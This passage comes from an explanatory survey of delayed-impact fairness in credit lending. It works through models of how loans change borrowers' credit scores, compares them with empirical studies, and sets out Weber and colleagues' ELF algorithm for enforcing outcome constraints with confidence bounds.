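on today's applicants. The fairness weight λ runs from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only unfairness does. Under the Rawlsian version, unfairness is the refusal rate of whichever group the lender refuses more often. After the first round of decisions, scores change, the same people apply again and the lender uses the same thresholds. One weight dominates another if it does at least as well in the second round on both the lender's loss and unfairness, and better on one of them.

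The main theorem concerns a disadvantaged applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point. If approving this applicant leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender in the next round than refusing them would, then every fairness weight below some positive threshold is dominated by a higher one. This includes a weight of zero, so ignoring fairness is never the best choice under this condition.

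To see why, take a lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so that it breaks even at a repayment chance of 5/6, or 83%. Suppose an applicant is at that point, and repaying the first loan would raise their chance of repaying the next one to 90%. The next loan would then be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the lender. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Since the applicant has an 83% chance of repaying the first loan, approval today is worth 0.33 in the second round. Refusing the applicant today brings no gain in that round.

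For a lender that counts only what it gains and loses on the loans it makes, the general formula is

second-round gain = L · (ρ⁺ − ρ*)

where L is the loss on a default, ρ* the break-even repayment chance and ρ⁺ the chance after one successful repayment. The gain is positive whenever repayment raises the borrower's score at all, provided that higher scores mean better repayment. So for this kind of lender the theorem's condition is easy to meet.

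The condition is harder to meet when unfairness is the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, which Valdrighi and colleagues call the egalitarian version. The lender may then refuse profitable applicants in the advantaged group, so the theorem needs two further conditions. The lender must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and the disadvantaged group must not end up with the lower refusal rate.

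To find out how many weights are dominated in practice, Valdrighi and colleagues drew 500,000 applicants from the 2003 distributions, 88% of them white and 12% Black. They computed the lender's best thresholds for 200 values of λ, applied the score changes and evaluated each policy on the population it had produced. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. A refusal lowered it by 50. They varied the gain from repayment, with these results under Rawlsian fairness:

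| Points gained by repaying | Dominated weights | Black applicants' threshold at the lowest undominated weight | Repayment chance at which a loan leaves the score unchanged | Repayment chance at which a loan is no worse than a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 | 80% | 53% |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 | 67% | 44% |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 | 50% | 33% |

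The threshold for Black applicants starts at about 655 in each case, and the threshold for white applicants doesn't change. The more a repayment helps a borrower, the further the lender can usefully go below its break-even point. The last two columns, which follow from the assumed score changes, show how much the 50-point penalty for refusal matters. When repayment adds 75 points, a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying can expect to lose 37.5 points from a loan, which is still less than the 50 points a refused applicant loses. Valdrighi and colleagues set the effect of a refusal at zero in their own account of lending, as Liu and colleagues do.

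The result reversed under egalitarian fairness. When repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points, the lender's threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as λ approached 0.4. White applicants are the large majority, so the profitable loans the lender gave up outweighed what it gained from Black applicants. Its second-round loss was lowest when λ was zero.

Even the Rawlsian result is limited in two ways. Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies only by their second-round results, which leaves out the extra losses that a fairer policy causes in the first round. Those losses are tiny for a threshold just under 655 but could be substantial for one at 550, and a lender deciding whether to adopt the fairer policy would have to add up both rounds. For applicants, they compare only refusal rates, and a group can have a lower refusal rate while its average score is falling.

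### Better accuracy from worse borrowers

One experiment by Valdrighi and colleagues gives reason for caution about measuring a lender's success by accuracy. They assumed that a default lowers a person's credit score by 150 points and that repayment and refusal leave it unchanged. They then compared two measures of the lender's performance. The first counts money, with a default costing as much as a repaid loan earns. The second counts mistakes, treating a loan to someone who defaults and a refusal of someone who would have repaid as equally bad. Under both measures, lending and refusing are equally good when the chance of repayment is 50%.

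As the fairness weight rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than repay. Many defaulted, and the group's average chance of repayment fell. The lender never made more money than it did with a weight of zero, but its accuracy improved, so larger fairness weights dominated small ones.

The reason is that people who are very likely to default are easy to classify. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. Suppose a default lowers this chance to 20%, while repaying leaves it unchanged. After a default, the lender refuses the person and is wrong only 20% of the time. If it approves the applicant in the first round, its expected error in the second is therefore 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%. If it refuses, the error stays at 50%. An institution that monitored only its classifier's accuracy would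 count the lower error as an improvement, even though half of the borrowers are expected to default and become less likely to repay.

The experiment is deliberately extreme, since repayment normally helps a borrower, but it is still relevant to any audit that uses accuracy to check whether a fairness policy has worked.

All of these simulations use score changes that the modelers chose. If the gain from repayment is positive and the lender's utility is measured in money, the Rawlsian theorem guarantees that some weights are dominated, and the simulation only shows how many. Liu and colleagues' result likewise depends on the chosen score changes of 75 and 150 points. Both models also assume that people whose scores have just risen by 75 points will repay as often as people who already had the higher score. Testing these results and assumptions requires data on what happens to actual borrowers.

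### What a default does to a credit score

*Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, measures how far credit scores fall when people stop paying their student loans. It uses a representative sample of credit reports and covers people who first fell 90 or more days behind between 2016 and 2019, comparing their scores in the quarters before and after the delinquency appeared. The first two columns of the table give the results, and the other two combine them with Liu and colleagues' assumptions.

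| Score before the delinquency | Average fall | Borrower's break-even chance if repayment adds 75 points | Smallest gain from repayment at which a lender with k = 4 is as strict as the borrower's interest requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 87 | 54% | 22 points |
| 620–659 | 143 | 66% | 36 points |
| 660–719 | 165 | 69% | 41 points |
| 720–759 | 165 | 69% | 41 points |
| 760 or higher | 171 | 70% | 43 points |

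An assumed fall of 150 points is thus about right for people with middling or high scores, but much too large for people below 620. This matters because demographic parity extends lending mainly to people with low scores. If repayment does add 75 points, a borrower in the lowest band breaks even at a 54% chance of repaying, rather than 67%. Lenders could then lend more to the group than the simulation suggests before its average score declined.

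The pattern also casts doubt on the outcome curve's assumption that Δ(x) rises with the score. If repayment adds 75 points, a borrower below 620 with a 50% chance of repaying can expect to lose 6 points, while one just above 620 with a 60% chance can expect to lose about 12. The second borrower is more likely to repay but would lose more points by defaulting. Δ would rise between the two only if the second borrower's chance of repaying were at least 63%. The true change at 620 is presumably more gradual than the bands suggest. But if Δ does fall over some range of scores, the outcome curve need not be concave, and a threshold need not be the best policy for the group.

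The last column concerns the assumption that the lender is stricter than the borrower's interest requires. When a default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns, the assumption holds only if repayment raises the score by more than a quarter of the points lost in a default. For people with high scores, that is more than about 40 points. The New York Fed's figures do not include gains from repayment, so they don't show whether the assumption is true. It must also be harder to satisfy near the top of the scale, where someone with a score of 800 can gain at most 50 points.

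Credit scores fell similarly in a later wave of delinquencies. The US government paused federal student loan payments during the pandemic, then kept missed payments off credit reports until late 2024. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that when delinquencies reappeared in the first quarter of 2025, scores fell by an average of 74 points for newly delinquent borrowers who had started below 620, 140 points for those between 620 and 719, and 177 points for those above 720. More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points, and more than a million lost at least 150.

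By the spring of 2026 many of these delinquencies had turned into defaults. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), about 3.6 million borrowers defaulted in the two quarters to March 2026. Defaulters' average score fell from 567 to 476 between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. That 91-point drop is close to the earlier figure for people who start with low scores, but it reflects more than a single loan, since 56% of the new defaulters with a credit card and nearly 40% of those with a car loan were also behind on those debts.

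The same caution applies to all the New York Fed's figures. They compare people's scores before and after a delinquency, and whatever stopped someone from paying a student loan may have damaged their credit record in other ways. The size of the fall also depends on when it is measured, because a delinquency stays on a credit report for seven years but affects the score less as it ages.

The payment pause also showed that scores can rise without repayment. In 2020 the government had delinquent student loans marked as current, and the median score of borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default rose from 501 to 575 within a year. This rise nearly equals the 75 points that Liu and colleagues assign for repaying a loan. A change in reporting rules doesn't by itself make people more likely to repay, so a model that fixes the chance of repayment at each score would have overestimated these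 borrowers' reliability.

### Loans to people just below the threshold

A lender's records show how approved borrowers fared, but not how they would have fared after a refusal. An experiment can measure the difference by approving some applicants at random. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, did this with a South African company that lent to working people. The standard loan ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

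In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches divided the new applicants they had rejected into hopeless cases and marginal ones. Software then randomly selected 325 of the 787 marginal applicants for the officers to approve. The officers, whose pay depended partly on how their loans performed, approved only 53% of them. They made loans to 2% of the other 462 applicants.

Because the second look was assigned at random, later differences between the two groups are effects of the second look. Doubling a difference gives a rough estimate of the effect of a loan on someone who received one. In the model's terms, the experiment measures Δ(x) − Δ₀(x), the benefit of selection over refusal, for people just below the lender's threshold, who are the first people a fairness rule would add. The experiment can't show whether borrowers ended up better off than before, because both groups might have improved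 or declined together.

Six to twelve months later, applicants who had received a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to be working. They were 7.4 points more likely to have an income above the poverty line and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the household. Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people keep their jobs through emergencies such as transport problems. Borrowers also seemed about 8% more stressed, although this estimate could be due to chance.

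The results for credit scores were different. Many applicants had too little credit history to have a score, and the second look made people about 7 percentage points more likely to have one, both one and two years later. Among people with a score, it had no detectable effect on the score itself. The margin of error rules out an average fall of more than about 11 points, or roughly 22 points per loan made. This comparison is slightly imperfect because the loans also changed who had a score.

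Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, as Liu and colleagues assume, scores should rise by an average of about 11 points per loan, or 5 or 6 per reconsidered applicant. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small, so its results are compatible with their numbers. The results are hard to reconcile with default subtracting 150 points and repayment adding nothing, because scores would then have fallen by an average of 43 points per loan. Valdrighi and colleagues' 50-point penalty for refusal also fits poorly. Combined with the expected gain from lending, it implies a gap of about 30 points between the two groups, but Karlan and Zinman found none. South African scores work differently from American ones, so these comparisons are only rough.

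Refusal hurt applicants' jobs and incomes rather than their credit scores, so a model that tracks only scores would miss the harm. In Karlan and Zinman's data, credit scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.10) with an index of economic and personal well-being, while having a score at all correlated slightly positively (0.12).

The lender in the experiment also appears to have made money on the marginal loans, although much less than on its ordinary loans, of which borrowers repaid 76.4% in full. It had therefore been turning away some people it could have served at a profit. In such a case, a rule that pushes the lender to approve more applicants may benefit both the lender and the borrowers.

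High interest rates make the lender less strict, which weakens the assumption that rules out extractive candidates (people the lender profits from while their scores fall). On a loan of 1,000 rand, the company collected 1,470 rand if the borrower paid on time. If the borrower repaid nothing, it lost 1,000 rand, about 2.1 times the 470 it would have earned. Ignoring staff costs, it broke even at a repayment chance of 68%, almost the same as the 67% at which a borrower's expected score stays the same in Liu and colleagues' simulation. If defaulters paid just one of the four instalments first, the company's break-even chance dropped to 57%. At 200% interest, a lender can therefore profit from people whose scores fall on average in the model. But the borrowers in this experiment did better on average than the people the company refused.

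Other borrowers may gain less. In a similar experiment in Manila, *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) randomly assigned credit to small-business owners near a lender's threshold. The results did not support the usual claim that access to credit increases profits, business size and household consumption.

### A loan that carries no risk for the lender

People usually argue that lenders are stricter than borrowers need because a bank loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. A credit-builder loan, which is meant to create a record of on-time payments, removes that risk. The lender puts the borrower's money in a locked account and releases it as the borrower makes payments.

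*Credit Building or Credit Crumbling* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) tested such a loan with a credit union in St. Louis. Borrowers made 12 monthly payments of about $54. After each payment, the credit union released $50 and kept the rest as a fee, which came to $48 over the year. It did not check applicants' credit reports, but it reported every payment, on time or late, to the credit bureaus, which treated the product as an ordinary instalment loan.

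More than 1,500 members who had expressed interest took part. The researchers randomly assigned some to the normal sign-up process and told the others that they first had to complete about an hour of online financial education. The extra step deterred many people, and within 18 months 30% of the first group had opened a loan, compared with 12% of the second. Burke and colleagues compared the two groups' credit scores after roughly 6, 12 and 18 months.

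The credit-builder loan had no effect on the average score, but its effect varied with how much instalment debt members already had. After six months, it had raised scores by an estimated 15 points for the third of members with the least existing debt of this kind and lowered them by an estimated 17 points for the third with the most. Lenders often group borrowers into bands only 20 to 40 points wide, so changes of this size can affect whether a person gets a loan and on what terms. About 40% of the people who opened a credit-builder loan were more than 30 days late with a payment at least once.

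In the group whose scores fell, much of the drop came from other debts. People who already had instalment loans fell behind on them more often, even though the new product required only $54 a month and returned most of it immediately. Burke and colleagues suggest that these borrowers paid too little attention to how tight their budgets would become, or were overconfident about keeping up. In this experiment, an additional loan changed how people handled the loans they already had, which is a problem for using general credit records to estimate ρ(x). It also means that the lender's profit, u(x), leaves out losses that its decision causes for other lenders.

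The assumption about the lender's strictness clearly fails in this experiment because the credit union bore none of the risk. It could cover its costs on members whose scores the loan would lower, so it had no financial reason to turn them away. In the basic model's terms, these members were extractive candidates, although the credit union was trying to help them and collected only a small fee. The assumption can therefore fail without predatory intent. Neither this experiment nor the South African one involved a lender that made substantial profits from borrowers while leaving them worse off on average.

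The results also suggest that Δ should depend on more than the credit score. The members who gained differed from those who lost in how much instalment debt they already had. A lender could easily find this out before offering the loan, and Burke and colleagues recommend screening for it. A threshold on the score alone could miss this difference, as could a constraint on the group's average, which stayed level while some members gained and others lost.

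Among members offered the normal sign-up process, the scores of those who opened a loan improved by 11 points more than the scores of those who did not. The random comparison shows that the loan had no average effect, so the people who chose it must have been improving anyway. A lender that estimated Δ by comparing borrowers with non-borrowers in its own records would have attributed those 11 points to the loan.

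## How can improvement, stagnation and decline each be written as a constraint?

A lender or regulator that cares how borrowers fare can set a requirement on their later outcomes, instead of equalising selection rates and hoping that this helps. It must then state the requirement in a form that a learning algorithm can check. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses a constraint function g(θ), where θ is a classifier. By convention, θ meets the requirement exactly when g(θ) is zero or less, and a positive value shows how far it falls short.

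Write E for the average later outcome that a group can expect if the lender uses θ. Any outcome will do if the lender can observe and measure it. Weber and colleagues give the example of an applicant's savings rate two years after the lending decision. In the one-round model the outcome is the credit score, so E is the group's present average plus its mean score change, μ_j + Δμ_j. The baseline τ is the average with which the lender compares E. The three outcomes then take these forms:

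- Improvement: g(θ) = τ − E
- Decline: g(θ) = E − τ
- Stagnation: g(θ) = |τ − E|, or |τ − E| − ε if the average may differ from the baseline by up to ε

For now, let τ be the group's present average, so that E − τ is simply Δμ_j.

### What each form really requires

The improvement form rules out decline but does not require improvement. When E equals τ, g is zero, so a classifier that leaves the average unchanged satisfies the constraint. Weber and colleagues write that g(θ) ≤ 0 if and only if Δμ_j > 0, but this equivalence fails in this case.

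The difference matters because a lender under pressure will go right up to the limit. Suppose a regulator in the five-level example keeps demographic parity and also requires that group A's average not decline. The lender's most profitable common selection rate then falls from 80% to 66%, A's harm threshold, where A's average stays the same. Its profit drops only from 24.5 to 24.4 per 100 applicants.

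Demanding that g be strictly below zero would not work either, because the lender would have no best policy. A selection rate of 65.9% would earn more than 65%, 65.99% would earn more than 65.9%, and so on. The practical solution is a margin m:

g(θ) = τ + m − E

This constraint requires the average to rise by at least a margin of m points. When m is 1, the common selection rate in the example falls to 63%.

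A classifier satisfies the decline form only by lowering the group's average or leaving it unchanged. With a margin, the form would require the lender to harm the group. If A's average had to fall by at least 5 points, the lender's cheapest way to comply would be to lend to 6% of the group, all at the lowest score level, where only 30% repay. Decline makes sense as a fairness criterion only if the rule forbids it, which means using τ − E again. The decline form, E − τ, does suit outcomes for which lower is better, such as a household's debt-to-income ratio.

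No finite amount of data can certify that a classifier meets an exact stagnation constraint, because the data only narrow E down to a range, and |τ − E| is zero at only one point in that range. Allowing a tolerance ε fixes this. But with or without a tolerance, a stagnation constraint limits a group's gains as strictly as its losses.

The example shows what this does to lending. At every score level the lender's expected profit and the borrower's expected score change are related by

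u(x) = Δ(x) / 56.25 − 1/3

so the lender's profit per member of group A is Δμ_A / 56.25 − β_A / 3, where β_A is the selection rate. If Δμ_A has to be zero, the first term disappears and every loan adds to the lender's loss. A profit-maximising lender therefore lends to nobody in A. The same happens in the linear model whenever the lender is stricter than the borrower's own interest requires, because the subtracted term is then positive. A less strict lender would have the opposite incentive, and would lend as widely as it could while keeping the average level.

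The table shows how the lender responds to each requirement on group A if it is otherwise free to maximise profit. The table also repeats the two static rules for comparison.

| Requirement | A selected | Δμ_A | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no decline | 20% | +8.25 | none |
| Rise of at least 9 points | 30% | +9.00 | 1% |
| Rise of at least 9.75 points | 40% | +9.75 | 2% |
| Stagnation within 5 points | 9.5% | +5.00 | 1.2% |
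| Exact stagnation, or the decline form | 0% | 0 | 4% |
| Equal opportunity | 42% | +8.95 | 19% |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −5.25 | 22% |

The ban on decline has no effect here because profit maximisation already raises A's average. It would affect a lender with extractive candidates, or one that also had to satisfy a static rule.

### Which baseline?

Weber and colleagues present their improvement form as a way to enforce the 2018 definition of long-term improvement, but in their running example τ is a different quantity. Liu and colleagues compare a group's later average with its present average. Weber and colleagues set τ to the average outcome in the historical data, which people reached after the existing classifier had made its decisions. If both classifiers start from the same population, E − τ is then

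Δμ_j under the new classifier − Δμ_j under the existing classifier

The two definitions agree only if the existing classifier leaves the group's average unchanged. Otherwise the same formula can be much stricter or much looser, depending on the lender's previous policy.

| Baseline for group A | τ minus A's present average | Selection rates in A that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Present average | 0 | 0% to 66% |
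| Result of an existing classifier that follows demographic parity | −5.25 | 0% to 80% |
| Result of an existing classifier that maximises profit | +8.25 | 20% to 44% |
| Result of an existing classifier that follows equal opportunity | +8.95 | 29% to 42% |

With the second baseline, a new classifier could lower A's average by 5 points and still count as fair, because the old classifier lowered it by more. A constraint that uses the third baseline prohibits relative harm.

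The last row shows the effect of replacing equal opportunity with the requirement that A do no worse than before. The lender would cut lending in A from 42% to 29%, just enough to keep A's gain of 8.95 points, and restore lending in B from 50% to 80%. B's gain would rise from 26.25 to 35.25 points and the lender's profit from 25.5 to 31.2. The change would hurt the members of A who would no longer get a loan, most of whom could have expected a small gain from one.

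A recession or a change in the scoring formula can move everyone's score, whatever the lender does. This doesn't affect a comparison between a new classifier and the existing one, as long as both face the same change. Liu and colleagues allow for outside influences in Δμ_j only if these leave the average unchanged. If a recession took 12 points off every score in group A, however, no selection rate could keep the group at its present average, since the best possible policy adds only 9.75 points.

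Under a present-average baseline, on the other hand, a lender isn't excused for harmful past practice. A regulator could set a separate constraint for each of the two baselines. Where refusals themselves do damage, as in medicine, the regulator might instead compare outcomes with the result of selecting nobody.

### Maximising the group's gain within a budget

A constraint leaves profit as the goal and the group's outcome as a limit. Liu and colleagues propose the reverse for a lender whose main purpose is to help the disadvantaged group. It chooses its policy for A so as to

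maximise Δμ_A, subject to: maximum profit − actual profit ≤ budget

They prove that the best policy is a threshold with the selection rate

β = min(β*, β_max)

where β* is the rate at the peak of the outcome curve and β_max is the highest rate the budget allows. The lender extends loans downwards from its profit-maximising threshold until it either runs out of money or reaches the people whom a loan would be expected to hurt.

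In the example, as the lender raises the share of group A that receives loans from 20% to 40%, each additional 1% costs it 0.032 per 100 applicants and adds 0.075 points to the group's average. A budget of 0.32 raises the share to 30% and the group's average gain to 9 points. A budget of 0.64, about 2% of profit, raises the share to 40%, where the gain peaks at 9.75 points. The lender leaves any budget beyond that unspent. Equal opportunity costs more than nine times as much as reaching the peak and raises A's average slightly less, because most of its cost comes from profitable loans the lender stops making to B. The outcome-based problem does not refer to B, so B keeps the 35.25 points it gains under profit maximisation.

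Requiring a rise in A's average and setting a budget for raising it produce the same set of policies, those selecting between 20% and 40% of A, but the regulator has to choose a different number in each case. No classifier here can meet a required rise of 10 points, whereas any budget, even zero, has a solution. But a regulator that sets a budget doesn't know in advance how much the group will gain. Liu and colleagues add that the scheme could support successful regulation only to the extent that the model of outcomes is accurate.

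Members of the same team later replaced the budget with a weight. In their scheme, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person a profit score and a welfare score. With the lending model's symbols and a weight w between 0 and 1, the lender approves everyone for whom

(1 − w) · u(x) + w · Δ(x) ≥ 0

For group A, this rule never approves levels 1 and 2, where both terms are negative, and it approves level 3 once w exceeds about 0.026. Any larger w, up to and including 1, therefore puts A at the peak of the outcome curve. By contrast, too heavy a penalty on the gap in selection rates took A into decline.

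Rolf and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off has diminishing returns: the more profit an institution has already given up, the less welfare it gains by giving up another unit. They illustrate this with 39,817 YouTube videos, using view counts as profit and an estimate of how unlikely a video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory as welfare. Relative to the policy with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further along the trade-off, giving up 5.2% of engagement raised average quality by only 0.3%.

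They also show that a lender under demographic parity behaves as though it had assigned a welfare score to each loan, positive for everyone in the disadvantaged group and negative for everyone in the advantaged one. In the example, demographic parity has the same effect as adding a bonus of about 1 to every loan to A, as much as the lender earns on a repaid loan, and a charge of about 0.2 to every loan to B. The bonus is the same whether the borrower is at level 5 and can expect to gain 52.5 points or at level 2 and can expect to lose 37.5. The rule overshoots because it rewards the lender for making loans to A whether or not they help.

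### Limiting the gap between groups

Some requirements concern the distance between two groups' later averages:

g(θ) = |E_A − E_B| − ε

Weber and colleagues list this form, and Jabbari and Wang base their whole analysis on it. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, use past data to learn policies that satisfy it. They suggest either choosing ε to suit the application or setting it to the gap under the existing policy, so that a new policy can't widen the gap. An algorithm can handle the absolute value as two constraints, E_A − E_B − ε ≤ 0 and E_B − E_A − ε ≤ 0.

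A lender can narrow a gap by raising the lower group's average or by lowering the higher group's. Suppose a rule requires only that B's lead over A not grow. A's average can rise by at most 9.75 points, so B's can rise by no more than that. The lender would lend to A at the rate that puts it at the peak of its curve, and cut lending to B from 80% to 19%. Compared with profit maximisation, A's average would be 1.5 points higher, B's would be 25.5 points lower, and the lender would lose 68% of its profit.

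If a stricter rule required B's lead to shrink by more than 9.75 points, refusing everyone in B would not be enough, and the lender could comply only by lending to people in B who were likely to default. Those loans would go to the lowest scores first, so Jabbari and Wang's result that thresholds remain optimal under a gap limit has to exclude this case. Elsewhere in the paper, they bar loans that are expected both to lose money and to lower the borrower's score, and the result holds under that condition.

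An algorithm that penalizes a gap between groups can also narrow it by making the group ahead worse off. Guo and colleagues study when to send messages reminding patients to pick up prescriptions. Women in their data picked up more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise the overall rate widened the difference. When the gap is too wide, their algorithm gives more weight to outcomes in the group that is behind and less to those in the group ahead. If the penalty grows large enough, the weight on the group ahead turns negative. Worse outcomes in that group then raise the algorithm's objective, which they warn may be undesirable in practice.

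Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a gap limit can cost, across all possible lenders and populations. In a single round, this price approaches 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the two groups' score distributions are almost identical. They find much lower costs over many rounds.

Other researchers had already applied the idea to long sequences of decisions. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) allows any requirement that two groups have equal outcomes on average, with a tolerance if needed. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and Dai, 2021) defines "return parity", which requires groups to have approximately equal long-run rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The survey by Gohar and colleagues describes a long-term benefit rate, which divides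 what a group receives by what it demands, so that a group with more applicants is entitled to more.

Requiring a minimum gain for B would stop the lender from closing the gap at B's expense. If B had to gain at least the 35.25 points it gains under profit maximisation, the smallest possible gap after one round would be 25.5 points wider than the present one. A stricter limit on the gap would be impossible to meet, which a regulator would benefit from knowing before imposing one.

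Another option is to look only at whichever group is worse off, as the Rawlsian measure used by Valdrighi and colleagues does for refusal rates. For average outcomes it would be

g(θ) = τ − min(E_A, E_B)

which is zero or less exactly when both groups reach the baseline. Holding B back never helps a lender to meet this requirement.

### Adding accuracy or static fairness limits

A lender can impose several constraints at once, and a classifier passes only if every g is zero or less. Weber and colleagues give two examples that could accompany an outcome constraint, neither of which requires data on borrowers' later condition. One is a minimum accuracy, with g equal to the required accuracy minus the expected accuracy. The other limits the difference between the groups' false positive rates, the rates at which the classifier approves people who would not repay.

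An accuracy limit cannot replace an outcome constraint. In the example, the classifier's accuracy in group A is 57% at the profit-maximising selection rate and 65% at a selection rate of 40%. It stays at 65% as the rate rises to 80%, because people at level 2 are as likely to repay as to default. A minimum accuracy of 65% would therefore allow both the best outcome for A and a decline of 5.25 points.

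Requirements that each sound reasonable can also be incompatible. Suppose a regulator wants equal opportunity, no decline in A's average, and a result for B at least as good as under profit maximisation. To give B that result, the lender has to approve at least 86% of the people in B who would repay. Equal opportunity then requires it to approve the same share of the people in A who would repay. That means lending to at least 76% of A, which lowers A's average by at least 3.9 points. No classifier can meet all three requirements, so the regulator would have to drop or loosen one.

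### Measures other than the average

Liu and colleagues left variance and individual outcomes to future work. Weber and colleagues point to existing methods for estimating the median, the variance and the conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome among a chosen share of people who fare worst. The lender could put any of these into g in place of E. The choice can reverse the ranking of policies, as the example shows for the score changes in group A:

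| | Profit maximisation | Peak of the outcome curve | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Gain 75 points | 17% | 31% | 51% |
| Lose 150 points | 3% | 9% | 29% |
| Mean change | +8.25 | +9.75 | −5.25 |
| Median change | 0 | 0 | +75 |
| Average change among the worst-hit 10% | −45 | −135 | −150 |

Demographic parity has by far the best median outcome, because just over half the group repays a loan under it. Profit maximisation has the best average outcome of the three policies among the worst-hit tenth, although lending to nobody would be better still. The policy with the highest mean outcome beats profit maximisation by only 1.5 points, and it triples the share of the group that defaults.

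Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that limits on group means don't guarantee fairness to individuals and can hide unfairness to subgroups. They suggest requiring the two groups' whole score distributions to be close, which would be a much stronger condition.

Weber and colleagues' form handles hidden subgroups more simply. E can be an average over any people who meet a stated condition, so a lender can write separate constraints for different parts of a group. For example, the St. Louis credit-builder loan would have met a "no decline" constraint on the overall average, but not one on the third of members with the most instalment debt. But each subgroup contains fewer people than the whole group, so the lender has less data to check each constraint.

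## How can a classifier meet the constraint when the effect of its decisions is unknown?

A lender can check every constraint in the five-level example with a formula because the example gives the expected score change, Δ(x). Real lenders don't know Δ(x). In the St. Louis experiment, even the direction of a loan's effect depended on how much instalment debt the borrower already had.

Weber and colleagues' algorithm, ELF (short for "Enforcing Long-term Fairness"), does not need the formula. It uses records of what happened to people after an existing classifier made decisions about them. ELF trains a new classifier on these records and releases it only if they give strong evidence that the new classifier meets the constraint.

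### Estimating outcomes from another classifier's decisions

Each record describes one person. It contains the person's group, the features the classifier uses, such as income and past debts, and the label it tries to predict, such as whether the person repaid. It also contains the existing classifier's prediction and the person's later outcome, such as their savings rate two years afterwards. In lending, the prediction amounts to a decision, since the lender approves the people it expects to repay.

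These outcomes followed the old decisions. A lender can easily run a new classifier on past applicants to see whom it would approve, but that doesn't reveal how those people would have fared. ELF deals with this by importance sampling, a technique that multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight:

weight = (probability that the new classifier makes the recorded decision) / (probability that the existing classifier made it)

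If the new classifier approves a person with features x with probability s_new(x), and the old one does so with probability s_old(x), the weight is s_new(x) / s_old(x) for an approved applicant and (1 − s_new(x)) / (1 − s_old(x)) for a refused one.

Suppose ten applicants have identical features. The existing classifier approves such people 20% of the time and approved two of these ten. The new classifier would approve them 60% of the time.

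| Recorded decision | People | Average savings rate two years later | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 | 6% | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |
| Refused | 8 | 3% | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

The ten people actually averaged 3.6%. Their weighted average is (2 × 3 × 6% + 8 × 0.5 × 3%) / 10 = 4.8%, which is what similar applicants would average if 60% of them got loans and the loans had the same results as before.

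Errors in the weighted average cancel out across many sets of records, but the estimate from any single set can still be inaccurate, especially when some weights are large. Here two people account for three-quarters of the estimate, and it would have been quite different if one of them had lost a job.

### From an estimate to a decision

ELF therefore asks how bad the true value of g could plausibly be. For the constraint g(θ) = τ − E, each member of the group provides one estimate of g, equal to τ minus that person's weighted outcome. With m members, ELF computes an upper confidence bound U in one of two ways:

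Student's t: U = average estimate + t · SD / √m

Hoeffding's inequality: U = average estimate + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

δ is the risk of error that the user accepts, SD is the standard deviation of the estimates, and a and b are the lowest and highest values an estimate can take. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is about 1.28 when δ is 10% and m is large. The first formula assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality requires only the limits a and b, but it gives a much wider margin.

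The lending example gives an idea of how many records this takes. Consider applicants from group A at level 3, who repay 70% of the time and gain an average of 7.5 points from a loan. A new classifier would approve 60% of them and so raise their average score by 4.5 points. The constraint requires only that the average not fall. With δ at 10%, the upper bound can be expected to reach zero at these numbers of level-3 applicants:

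| Existing classifier approves | Applicants needed with Student's t | Applicants needed with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,560 | 25,900 |
| 5% | 6,240 | 414,000 |
| 1% | 31,200 | 10.4 million |

Every figure in the middle column corresponds to about 312 loans. A lender can learn the effect of loans only from people who received one, so it learns slowly if it rarely approves such applicants. With this many loans, the new classifier has only an even chance of passing. For a 90% chance, the lender would need about four times as many.

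ELF splits the records into two parts, which in the published experiments held 60% and 40% of the data. It uses the larger part to find the most accurate classifier that seems likely to pass the test, then tests only that candidate on the smaller part. The split is necessary because the search compares many classifiers, and the one it selects usually scores well partly by chance. For the same reason, ELF doubles the margin of error during the search, since it would otherwise often choose a candidate that later failed the test.

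If U is zero or less in the test, ELF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns the answer "No Solution Found".

Constraints on stagnation or on the gap between groups require both lower and upper bounds, and Weber and colleagues explain how to combine separate intervals to get them. For instance, if the intervals from the records are 610 to 618 for group A's later average and 640 to 650 for group B's, the gap can be at most 40 points.

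### What the guarantee promises

If θ is whatever ELF returns, Weber and colleagues prove that

Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

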